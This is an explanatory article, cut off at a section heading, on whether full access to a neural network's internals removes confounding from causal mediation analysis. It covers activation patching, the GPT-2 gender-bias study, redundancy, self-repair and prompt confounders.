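# Whether full access to a neural network's internals removes confounding from mediation analysis

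## Mediation analysis and its use on neural networks

Mediation analysis studies how a cause produces a known effect. It splits the effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Health and social scientists have used it for decades, mostly to find out why a treatment or programme works. Since 2020, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, where the intermediate variables are numbers inside the model that anyone with the model's files can read and overwrite.

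### Direct and indirect effects

The usual teaching example is a drug with a side effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) describes a treatment that gives some patients a headache. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease.

In this example, the drug is the cause (health researchers also say "exposure" or "treatment") and recovery is the outcome. Aspirin is the mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. The indirect effect is the part of the drug's effect that passes through aspirin, and the rest is the direct effect. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes their association differ from the effect of one on the other. If severe illness makes patients more likely to take aspirin and also slows their recovery, aspirin takers will do worse than other patients even if aspirin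 is harmless. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. For example, a nurse who gives every patient exactly two tablets, whether or not they have a headache, is intervening on aspirin.

To make "passes through" precise, write x = 1 for taking the drug and x = 0 for not taking it. M(x) is the amount of aspirin a particular patient would take under x, and Y(x, m) is the same patient's outcome under x with aspirin set to m. Putting one inside the other gives Y(x, M(x')), the outcome under x with aspirin at the amount the patient would have taken under x'. So Y(0, M(1)) is the outcome of a patient who does not get the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led to. Three quantities follow:

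- total effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- natural direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- natural indirect effect: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The natural direct effect is the change in outcome when a patient is given the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when the patient is not given the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have with it. These effects are called "natural" because each patient's aspirin dose is one they would take either with or without the drug. Fixing the same dose for everybody gives the controlled direct effect instead, which has no indirect counterpart.

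Suppose a patient would score 50 on a recovery scale without the drug and 65 with it. The score would be 70 with the drug but without the extra aspirin, and 45 with the extra aspirin but without the drug. The total effect is 15 (65 − 50), the direct effect is 20 (70 − 50), and the indirect effect is −5 (45 − 50), so the extra aspirin cancels a quarter of the drug's direct benefit.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the aspirin takes away five points with or without the drug, but they need not add up in other cases. Pearl considered a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The combination of drug and aspirin cures this patient, so the total effect of treatment is as large as it can be. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect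 as defined above is zero too.

One way to avoid this is to measure the indirect effect with the drug given, as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). That version and the natural direct effect always sum to the total effect. Researchers use both versions of the indirect effect on neural networks. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, keeps the rest of the network at the changed input, while the early work on language models kept it at the original one. Two papers can therefore correctly report different indirect effects for the same component of the same network.

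### What the analysis assumes about people

No patient is both treated and untreated, so nobody observes all of these outcomes. Pearl noted that the only way to learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment is to treat that patient, who then no longer belongs to the untreated group. Researchers settle for averages, and estimate them by comparing different people. In the simplest case, with no confounding anywhere, the average natural indirect effect equals

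sum over m of E[Y | x = 0, m] × (P(m | x = 1) − P(m | x = 0)).

For each amount of aspirin m, the researcher takes the average outcome among untreated people who took that amount and weights it by how much the drug changes the share of people who take that amount. The researcher can get both quantities from ordinary records. But the resulting estimate of aspirin's effect also includes the effects of any other differences between people who take a lot of aspirin and people who take little. If heavy users are sicker, aspirin looks worse than it is.

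Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, give four assumptions about confounding that natural effects require:

1. There is no unobserved confounder of the exposure and the outcome.
2. There is no unobserved confounder of the mediator and the outcome.
3. There is no unobserved confounder of the exposure and the mediator.
4. There is no confounder of the mediator and the outcome, observed or unobserved, that the exposure itself affects.

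Assigning the drug by coin toss prevents confounding between the drug and recovery, and between the drug and aspirin, because nothing about a patient influences the coin. Aspirin and recovery can still be confounded, because patients decide for themselves how much aspirin to take. So a mediation analysis can be confounded even in a perfect randomized trial, and researchers often do little about it. Schuler and colleagues cite a review of 206 mediation analyses in psychology and psychiatry, in which fewer than half of the papers controlled for confounders. Researchers cannot rule out unobserved confounders from the data. The best they can do is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong such a confounder would have to be to overturn the result, but fewer than one in twenty of the reviewed studies included this.

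The hardest assumption to picture is that the exposure does not affect any confounder of the mediator and outcome. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a fictional programme for people with both bipolar disorder and a chronic illness. The programme first teaches patients to manage their psychiatric symptoms, and later gives them a case manager who helps them make good use of medical care. Good use of care is the mediator, and quality of life is the outcome. Better symptom management probably improves both, so it is a confounder that the programme affects. Ignoring it leaves the estimate confounded, but adjusting for it as though it were a fixed trait of the patient, like age, biases the estimate of the direct effect.

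*Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2017) also describes a more technical requirement. Given the background variables, the outcome a person would have under one exposure with the mediator at m must be statistically independent of the mediator value the same person would have under the other exposure. No experiment on people can confirm this, because it relates what would happen to the same person under two exposures, only one of which can occur.

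Two further assumptions do not concern common causes. The first is consistency, which ties hypothetical outcomes to recorded ones: if a person did take the drug and did take an amount m of aspirin, the recorded outcome is Y(1, m). Discussing the simpler case of an exposure alone, Nguyen and colleagues remark that this seems like an obvious fact but is an assumption. A person's outcome under a given exposure or mediator value has to be well defined however the person came to have that value. It is not well defined if one person's vaccination changes another's risk, or if a person would respond differently to a chosen treatment than to an assigned one. The same problem would arise with aspirin if the records showed only whether patients took it, while some took one tablet and others six.

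Positivity requires that each value of the mediator occur among otherwise comparable cases, so that P(M = m | x, background variables) > 0. The same applies to each value of the exposure. If the bipolar programme meets in groups, and patients with severe mobility problems never attend, the data contain no treated patients of that kind, and researchers cannot learn from the data what treatment would do for them. Researchers can at least check positivity by looking for such gaps.

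### Networks and activation patching

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers these steps use, and after that every step is a known function. A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, takes a piece of text (the prompt) and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. An activation is a number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) write every component of such a model as h = f(g), where g is the input from earlier components, f is the component's function, and h is the resulting activation.

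Mediation analyses of neural networks often study neurons and attention heads. A neuron is one number in the vector a layer produces. An attention head computes weights that determine how much the representation of one word draws on the words before it. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 heads in 12 layers. The largest has 1,200 heads, and Yan and colleagues count 76,800 neurons in it.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the connected functions that make up a neural network as the full causal graph of the model's behaviour. On that view, any component between input and output can serve as a mediator, and researchers do not have to guess which causal arrows exist, because the code specifies them.

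The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation during one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one activation with its saved value and letting all later steps proceed normally. If "Paris" gains probability at the expense of "Rome", that activation carries some of the difference between the two landmarks. Repeating the procedure for every component shows where in the network the difference is carried.

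Yan and colleagues put the overwriting into one equation. With a switch s that is 1 for a patched component and 0 for any other, the activation in the patched run is

h = (1 − s) × f(g) + s × h',

where h' is the saved value and g already includes the consequences of any earlier patch.

This procedure is almost identical to mediation analysis. If the Colosseum prompt is x = 0 and the Louvre prompt is x = 1, the patched run yields Y(0, M(1)), which nobody can observe in a patient. This is the basis for the view that full access to a network removes confounding.

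The replacement value can also come from sources other than a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, because zero has no special meaning for most activations and can push the network into states it never enters by itself. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over a dataset. Another variant, common in early work on factual recall, needs only one prompt. The experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words, then copies activations from the undisturbed run into the disturbed one to see which restore the original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer using a second prompt because it lets the experimenter choose what to vary. For example, the Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching between them doesn't disrupt how the network processes English,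 whereas zeroing a component removes everything it does.

Replacing an activation with its mean and replacing it with its value from another prompt both remove what varies across the prompts and keep what is constant, so *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) groups them together. The two methods still measure different things. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation once, while resampling inserts many actual activations and averages their effects. In a non-linear network the two can give different results, and the average activation may be one that no prompt produces. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) counts the replacement value, the output measure and the reference set of inputs among the often unstated decisions that results depend on.

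The result of patching also depends on its direction. An experimenter can copy activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one to see what restores the behaviour, or from the corrupted prompt into the clean one to see what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that fires only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. Pearl's patient example has the same structure, with drug and aspirin in place of A and B. The two directions of patching correspond to the two versions of the indirect effect, one with the cause switched off and one with it switched on.

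### The study of gender bias in GPT-2

Researchers were already forcing single neurons on and off in 2017 and 2018. According to Mueller and colleagues, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) made causal methods of this kind popular. It uses Pearl's definitions directly, with a neuron or an attention head as the mediator in place of aspirin.

Vig and colleagues' main prompts combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, giving 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by that of the stereotypical one. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio below 1 means a bias towards the stereotype. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1.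 They defined effects as proportional changes, so the total effect for this prompt is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

A neuron's indirect effect was measured by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". Its direct effect was measured by putting "man" in the prompt and holding the neuron at the value it takes when the prompt contains "nurse".

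The average total effect on these prompts was about 112 in the small GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. In a copy of the small model with random weights it was 0.12, so the model learned the bias. The size of these averages calls for some caution, because a ratio has no upper limit and a prompt with a very lopsided starting point can outweigh many milder ones. In the small model, the average was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for male ones. However, Vig and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures of bias and found the results robust.

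Patching 4% of the neurons in the small model matched the effect of patching all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings (the vectors that first represent each word) and the first layer after them. Most of the remaining neurons added nothing to the effect or reduced it. The indirect effects of the small model's neurons summed to only 4.0 when each was patched alone, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. So a neuron's individual indirect effect can be a very poor guide to what it contributes alongside others.

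To study attention heads, the researchers needed prompts in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They swapped "she" for "he" and compared the probabilities of a continuation that fits the nurse ("was caring") and one that fits the farmer ("was screaming"). Effects were far smaller here, 0.25 in the small model. Ten of its 144 heads were enough to match the effect of all of them, and the first six the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. Heads also behaved much more additively than neurons. Across model sizes, the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, and direct and indirect effects added up to approximately the total effect, which Vig and colleagues called surprising in such a non-linear model.

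Later work has qualified some of these findings. Yan and colleagues patched pairs of heads in the small GPT-2, on the same family of pronoun prompts, and found that a pair's joint effect often differed clearly from the sum of its two separate effects. The total can still be nearly additive, since gains in some pairs can offset losses in others, but near-additivity in the total does not mean that heads work independently. The concentration in the middle layers may not be general either. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that in Llama-7B, a larger and newer model, the heads whose removal mattered most were spread over all layers, though it used different prompts and a different intervention. The method has held up better than the findings about where the effects are located. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*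 (2026) uses activation replacement to diagnose gender bias in models that process images as well as text.

### A toy network

Vig and colleagues changed a word in the prompt, set neurons and heads, and described what they found in terms of gender. But no single activation in GPT-2 is "gender". If the model has such a thing inside it, it is a high-level variable, meaning a variable defined as a function of many activations. A network with two inputs, a and b, is enough to show the difference:

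- first hidden activation: h1 = a
- second hidden activation: h2 = b
- output: y = 3 × h1 − h2 + 2 × a
- high-level variable: z = h1 + h2

The activations h1 and h2 are ordinary mediators, and an experimenter can patch either one. Input a affects the output through h1 and also through the term 2 × a, which bypasses the hidden activations. Input b affects the output only through h2. The variable z is not used in computing y. It is defined only by an alignment map, the function that maps each setting of the activations to the high-level value it represents. Here the map adds h1 and h2, so many different pairs of activation values give the same z.

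## The argument that full access removes confounding

Researchers rarely state explicitly that access to a network's internals removes confounding. More often, they compare networks with systems that are hard to observe and harder to manipulate. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one, states that researchers can measure and manipulate the smallest variables in a deep learning model "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those in weather, brains or economies. *The Hydra Effect* describes causal analysis of networks as almost the opposite of causal analysis elsewhere, because researchers know the causal model with complete certainty, can read every variable at once, and can quickly carry out long chains of interventions.

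The argument usually compares neural networks with brains. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside networks), lists the advantages of studying networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of stimuli without recording noise, and can return to the same neurons later. They also know how the neurons connect and how strong each connection is, while neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare interventions on networks with drugs, brain stimulation and gene knockouts, and note that the "level of control" over artificial networks permits finer experiments than switching parts off. *Mechanistic?* (2024) gives the ability to intervene as the reason researchers can study networks rigorously but not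 the human brain.

*Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) uses mediation analysis to test how well language models comprehend questions. It argues that its causal graph contains every relevant variable, so there are no unmeasured confounders. But the researchers drew that graph themselves, so its completeness is an assumption. The argument is much stronger when the graph is the network's own computation, because the code determines which variables depend on which.

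Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can read every activation.
2. They know the function that computes each activation, and nothing but the input and other activations enters these functions.
3. They can set any activation without changing anything that comes before it.
4. They can run the same input again, with or without the change.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise holds for anyone who has the model's files, but not for outsiders studying a closed commercial model. Having the files is an advantage over brain research. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) includes an unobserved variable in its standard diagrams of brain experiments, and the variables that brain researchers do observe are often indirect, such as blood oxygen in place of neural activity.

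The argument relies mainly on its second premise to rule out confounding. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2), where the input X is the only external variable and the network has no internal randomness. Any common cause of an activation and the output must therefore be the input or another activation, and researchers can observe all of these. The argument does not cover how researchers chose the inputs.

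However, knowing all the functions doesn't by itself explain a network's behavior. Millière and Buckner point out that someone could write out a language model as one composite function and still be unable to say why it behaves as it does in a given case. The causal graph alone also provides limited information. As *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes, intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the architecture that the researcher already had. The interesting question is therefore almost always how much one component affects another, and on which inputs, rather than whether it does.

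The third premise is also true, and hard to match outside a computer. A drug that changes one brain region usually reaches others, whereas overwriting an activation leaves every earlier step unchanged. But later steps still receive everything else that the original input produced, so setting an activation does not isolate it from the rest of the network, which affects what the result means.

The blog post *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* gives the reasoning for the fourth premise. Nobody can rewind time to give a patient a different treatment, but one can change the line of a computer program that assigns the treatment and run the program again. If the program uses random numbers, one must also hold the random seed constant. *The Hydra Effect* similarly treats the noise in networks with random steps as an additional input.

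### Reading an activation and setting it

The first premise gets mentioned most often, but reading activations does not identify an indirect effect. Weichwald and Peters give an example with three variables, relabelled here:

- U is random.
- V = U + noise
- W = V + 5 × U + noise

All the random terms are independent and have the same variance. Among recorded cases, those with V one unit higher have W about 3.5 units higher on average, because a high V tends to come with a high U. But setting V one unit higher raises W by only 1. Adjusting for the confounder U works in this example because V has noise of its own. Cases with the same U therefore still differ in V, and comparing them gives the correct answer of 1.

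A trained network normally has no such noise. In the toy network introduced earlier, h1 always equals a, and the output is y = 3 × h1 − h2 + 2 × a. With b = 0, so that h2 = 0, four runs are possible when a and h1 are each either 0 or 1:

| Run | a | h1 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| h1 overwritten | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| h1 overwritten | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In normal runs, y rises by 5 for each unit of h1. This slope is the total effect of a. Setting h1 to 1 while a stays at 0 gives an indirect effect of 3, and changing a while h1 stays at 0 gives a direct effect of 2. Someone who only records activations sees only the normal runs, so they could mistake the total effect of 5 for the effect of h1.

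Adjusting for a doesn't help here. Once a is fixed, h1 has only one possible value, so we can't compare runs with the same a and different h1. This violates positivity because P(h1 = m | a) is zero for every m other than a. Every formula of the form y = c × h1 + (5 − c) × a fits the recorded runs perfectly, whether c is 3, 0 or 500, so recording more runs would not determine c.

The same happens in a real network, where the full input determines every activation. A researcher could hold only part of the input fixed, for example by comparing different prompts that mention the same profession. The activation would then vary, but so would other features of the prompts.

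Probing runs into a version of this problem. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples, which would not show that the pond uses the word for anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes training probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable on any layer from those of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights in place of the learned ones. In a similar test on parts of speech, only probes on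 the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

The second and third premises close this gap. Anyone who knows the function for y can see that the coefficient of h1 is 3 without running anything, and patching evaluates the same function when it is too large to read. Health researchers need positivity because they have to estimate the outcome function from cases, and they cannot do so for combinations of values that have no cases. With a network, researchers can evaluate the function at any combination of values, including combinations that no input produces.

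The drawback is that a run with a = 0 and h1 = 1 never occurs without intervention, even though each value is ordinary on its own. An exact indirect effect therefore measures how the network responds in a state it would not otherwise enter.

### What happens to the assumptions

A network satisfies some of the assumptions that mediation analysis makes about people. Others are plainly false in a network, and this does no harm only because the researcher computes both runs rather than inferring one from other cases.

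| Assumption | Status in a network |
|---|---|
| No unobserved confounder of exposure and outcome | Unnecessary. The researcher chooses both inputs and runs both. |
| No unobserved confounder of exposure and mediator | Unnecessary. The same two runs give both values of the mediator. |
| No unobserved confounder of mediator and outcome | True inside the network, but there are many observed ones, and adjusting for them fails for lack of positivity. Overwriting the mediator makes adjustment unnecessary. |
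| No confounder of mediator and outcome that the exposure affects | False, and unnecessary. |
| Outcome under one exposure independent of the mediator under the other | Trivially true for a given pair of inputs, since both are then fixed numbers. |
| Consistency | True for a specified activation vector. Overwriting it with its own value leaves the output unchanged. |
| Positivity | False once the input is fixed, and unnecessary. |

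Some confounders are themselves affected by the exposure, as symptom management was in the programme for people with bipolar disorder and a chronic illness. Neural networks contain many such variables. Suppose the toy network has one more step at the start, k = a, so that h1 = k and y = 3 × h1 − h2 + 2 × k. The activation k depends on the input and affects both the mediator and the output.

To measure the indirect effect through medical care, health researchers would need a patient who has an untreated person's symptoms but uses care as a treated person would. No experiment can produce this patient. In the network, setting k = 0 and h1 = 1 produces exactly this case in a fraction of a second.

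Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the same structure surrounds every component in a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Whatever an early component adds can therefore reach the output both through a given later component and around it. When researchers patch the later component, the early one in effect has two values in a single run, because its value under the replacement prompt has shaped the patched activation while its value under the original prompt shapes everything else. Statisticians call such a variable a "recanting witness". It normally prevents them from recovering the effect along one path from experiments, but researchers can still compute a patched run.

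Full access can make the no-confounding assumptions unnecessary without making them true. The input and the earlier layers confound every correlation between activations and outputs across prompts, so a researcher who believes that networks contain no confounding might mistake such a correlation for an effect. The assumptions are unnecessary only for someone who computes the runs, which requires a mediator that can be set in one definite way. An activation vector can be set this way, but whether a high-level variable such as "gender" can is a separate question.

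### The result that survives

Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect as

IE(m; x; z, z1, z2) = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2)).

Here m is the measure of the output, x is the input, z is the component, z1 is the value that z takes in the normal run, and z2 is the replacement. The "do" marks a value that someone has set. (This version subtracts the patched run from the normal one, so the sign is the reverse of the one used for the drug and aspirin.)

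Once the input, component, replacement value and output measure are chosen, full access gives the indirect effect exactly. For example, the input could be "The Colosseum is in", the component one attention head at the last word, the replacement value that head's activation on "The Louvre is in", and the output measure the probability of "Paris". The indirect effect is then the difference between two computed probabilities, so there is no confounding and nothing to estimate. Changing the input, replacement value or output measure gives a different effect, which can also be computed exactly.

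Averages over many prompts are less certain because they have ordinary sampling error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* explains that the result for a given input and intervention is a set of values, not a probability distribution, and becomes random only when researchers sample the inputs and interventions. The sampling error can be large. *The Hydra Effect* reports that results varied substantially with the prompt that supplied the replacement activation, and it averages over 15 such prompts for each original prompt.

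*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction. It argues that the quantity in a mediation analysis is identifiable, meaning that the available evidence determines it uniquely, because researchers have fully specified both the model and the intervention. The further claim that the mechanism is located in a component with a high effect is not identifiable. The paper attributes this to overdetermination, since networks often contain several pathways that would each be enough to produce the behaviour.

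### Exact effects in a redundant network

The paper illustrates overdetermination with a smaller network than the toy above. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal activations, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either copy alone would be enough to ensure this.

Suppose X changes from 0 to 1, so that the total effect is 1. Setting A to 1 while X stays at 0 changes the output to 1, so the indirect effect through A is 1. The same is true of B, and the two indirect effects add up to twice the total. Setting A to 0 while X stays at 1 leaves the output at 1, because B is still 1, so the indirect effect through A is now 0, and so is the one through B. All four values are exact, but one could conclude from the first two that each activation carries the whole effect, and from the last two that neither carries any.

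A circuit is a set of components that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is switched off. Looking for one does not help at first, because A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied, and because the network is symmetrical, there is no principled way to choose between them.

More interventions help here. If A were the whole mechanism, setting B to 1 while X is 0 would change nothing, but it turns the output to 1. The same kind of test rules out B as the whole mechanism. Only an account that includes both activations predicts every result. Trying all the interventions therefore reveals everything about this network, and no confounder biases the results. It is a mistake, though, to expect one exact effect to show where the behaviour comes from.

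### Self-repair

In that network both copies are always active. Language models can also contain components that change what they do when another component fails. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the company's Chinchilla family. It used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

The researchers compared two measures of each layer's importance. The first was the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The second was how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt and all later layers are recomputed. This is the prompt's indirect effect through that layer, with the original prompt in place. It should be at least as large as the direct effect, because replacing the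 layer's output also deprives later layers of the original output, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

To find out why, the researchers knocked out one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every other layer. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they knocked out attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

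The MLP layers, which hold the neurons and alternate with the attention layers, also responded. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was removed. The attention and MLP responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

At layer 23 of 32 in the study, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in later compensation in a linear fit. But almost all the compensation at that depth came from MLP layers lowering the score less, so the 92% doesn't measure backup layers taking over. Compensation was also incomplete, because knocking out an attention layer after the 13th layer still lowered the score on average, though by much less than its direct effect would suggest.

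Self-repair can make an important component appear to have no effect, as a simple formula from the paper shows. Let the input be u, let the component x normally equal u, and let the output be y = x + f, where the backup f is 0 when x equals u and u otherwise. In a normal run, x supplies the entire output. If x is set to 0, the backup supplies it instead, so y doesn't change and the measured effect of x is zero. The researchers concluded that a low effect does not show that a component is unimportant, and that important components may be especially robust to removal. They left open whether the layer responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the one that would produce it if that layer were removed.

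Earlier researchers saw backup behaviour in GPT-2 and suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Chinchilla shows the same behaviour but was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

### Components that depend on one another

Later work has measured this dependence directly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* takes the difference between the two versions of a component's indirect effect as a quantity of interest, the interaction:

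INT = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] − [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))].

In the network with two copies, the interaction for A is 0 − 1 = −1. A negative value means a component matters less when the rest of the network is working normally, which is typical of redundancy. The interaction is zero in the linear toy network, which is why the separate effects of 3 and 2 add up to the total effect of 5.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the size of the interaction is at most the product of three things: how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. This helps explain why the attention heads in the study by Vig and colleagues behaved so additively, since swapping "she" for "he" moves everything only a little.

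The two versions of the indirect effect can differ greatly when the changes are larger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each version and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.996 for a task in which the prompts differed by one singular or plural word, but 0.603 in the small GPT-2 for the gender-bias prompts and as low as 0.10 in the largest GPT-2 for a task about comparing numbers.

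In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' main case study, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had traced this ability to a circuit made up of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. The circuit includes "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backup heads, which they found by disabling the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched activations between these prompts and others in which no name repeats, and measured the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names.

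Restoring a single name mover, head 9 in layer 9, in a run on the prompt without a repeated name widened the gap by 2.575, the largest effect of any of the 144 heads. Overwriting that head alone in a run on the normal prompt shrank the gap by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. Restoring one of them alone did almost nothing, because the later heads that use its information were still processing the prompt without a repeated name. Each ranking therefore misses heads that the circuit needs.

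Knocking out the 26 heads of the circuit reduced the gap by 4.75, but knocking out all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. No single number could describe what the other 118 heads contribute, because their effect depends on the circuit. Knocking them out reduces the gap by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but increases it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, since they then favour the wrong name.

The measurements also only partly fit the idea of a backup. Of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Another backup head fits the original description much better, because its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the researchers knocked out the name movers.

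In a second paper from October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues try to recover the intuitive ranking. They start from a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw made no difference to the outcome, even though it broke the bottle. They adopt the solution of holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, so that the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

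In a network, this means holding some later components at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. Ordinary patching in GPT-2 gave the backup heads an effect of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. Averaged over different choices of which later components to hold, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The averaged result matches what most people would say about the intact network, but this technique measures something different from ordinary patching and is not always the better choice. In an automated search for circuits, holding all the eligible components made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it produced circuits that were more specific to the task but worse on two other measures of quality.

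Full access lets researchers run any of these experiments, and each additional intervention can rule out some accounts of the mechanism, but it is hard to know which to run. In the network with two copies, a few interventions on single activations were enough. But in a language model, a backup may become active only on certain prompts and only after a particular group of heads has failed. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the only methods guaranteed to account for every interaction search through combinations of components, and there are about 2 × 10^43 combinations of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small alone.

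## Confounding that enters from outside the network

Once researchers have chosen two prompts and an activation to patch, full access lets them compute the exact indirect effect. But they usually want to attribute that effect to something more general than the two prompts, such as toxicity or gender. They can't tell from the activations whether this attribution is right, because that depends on how the prompts differ.

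### Prompts that differ in several ways

Suppose that in the toy network, input a is 1 if a prompt contains an insult, and input b is 1 if the prompt is about politics rather than cooking. As before, h2 = b and y = 3 × h1 − h2 + 2 × a. A researcher studying how insults affect the output compares a polite prompt about cooking (a = 0, b = 0) with an insulting one about politics (a = 1, b = 1). Copying h2 from the second run into the first changes the output by −1. This indirect effect is exact, but the change in topic causes it, not the insult. If both prompts had been about cooking, the same patch would have changed nothing. If nine out of ten pairs differ in topic as well as in insults, the average effect through h2 is −0.9, and adding more pairs in the same proportion won't bring it closer to zero.

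Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confounder of this kind in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations to make its output express some concept. The vector is often the average activation on examples of the concept minus the average on other examples. Xenos and colleagues computed such vectors for ten concepts, once with a natural mix of topics and once with about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The skewed examples gave a vector that pointed largely in the direction of the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction), and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. Since the researchers created the skew themselves, there is little doubt that it caused the drop.

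The layout of a prompt can mislead researchers in the same way. Some have trained probes to detect whether a model is processing a test question or a real user's request. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while users write freely. A probe trained in the usual way on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests, but it also labelled 94.5% of real user requests as tests after another model had rewritten them in benchmark format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing the format had almost no effect, so the probe had mostly learned the format.

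The model's own answer can be a confounder. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. On contradictory pairs, success nearly always means answering "contradiction" and failure means answering "entailment". The difference between average activations on successes and failures therefore mostly reflects which answer the model gave, and may have little to do with reasoning.

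### The study of toxicity and topic

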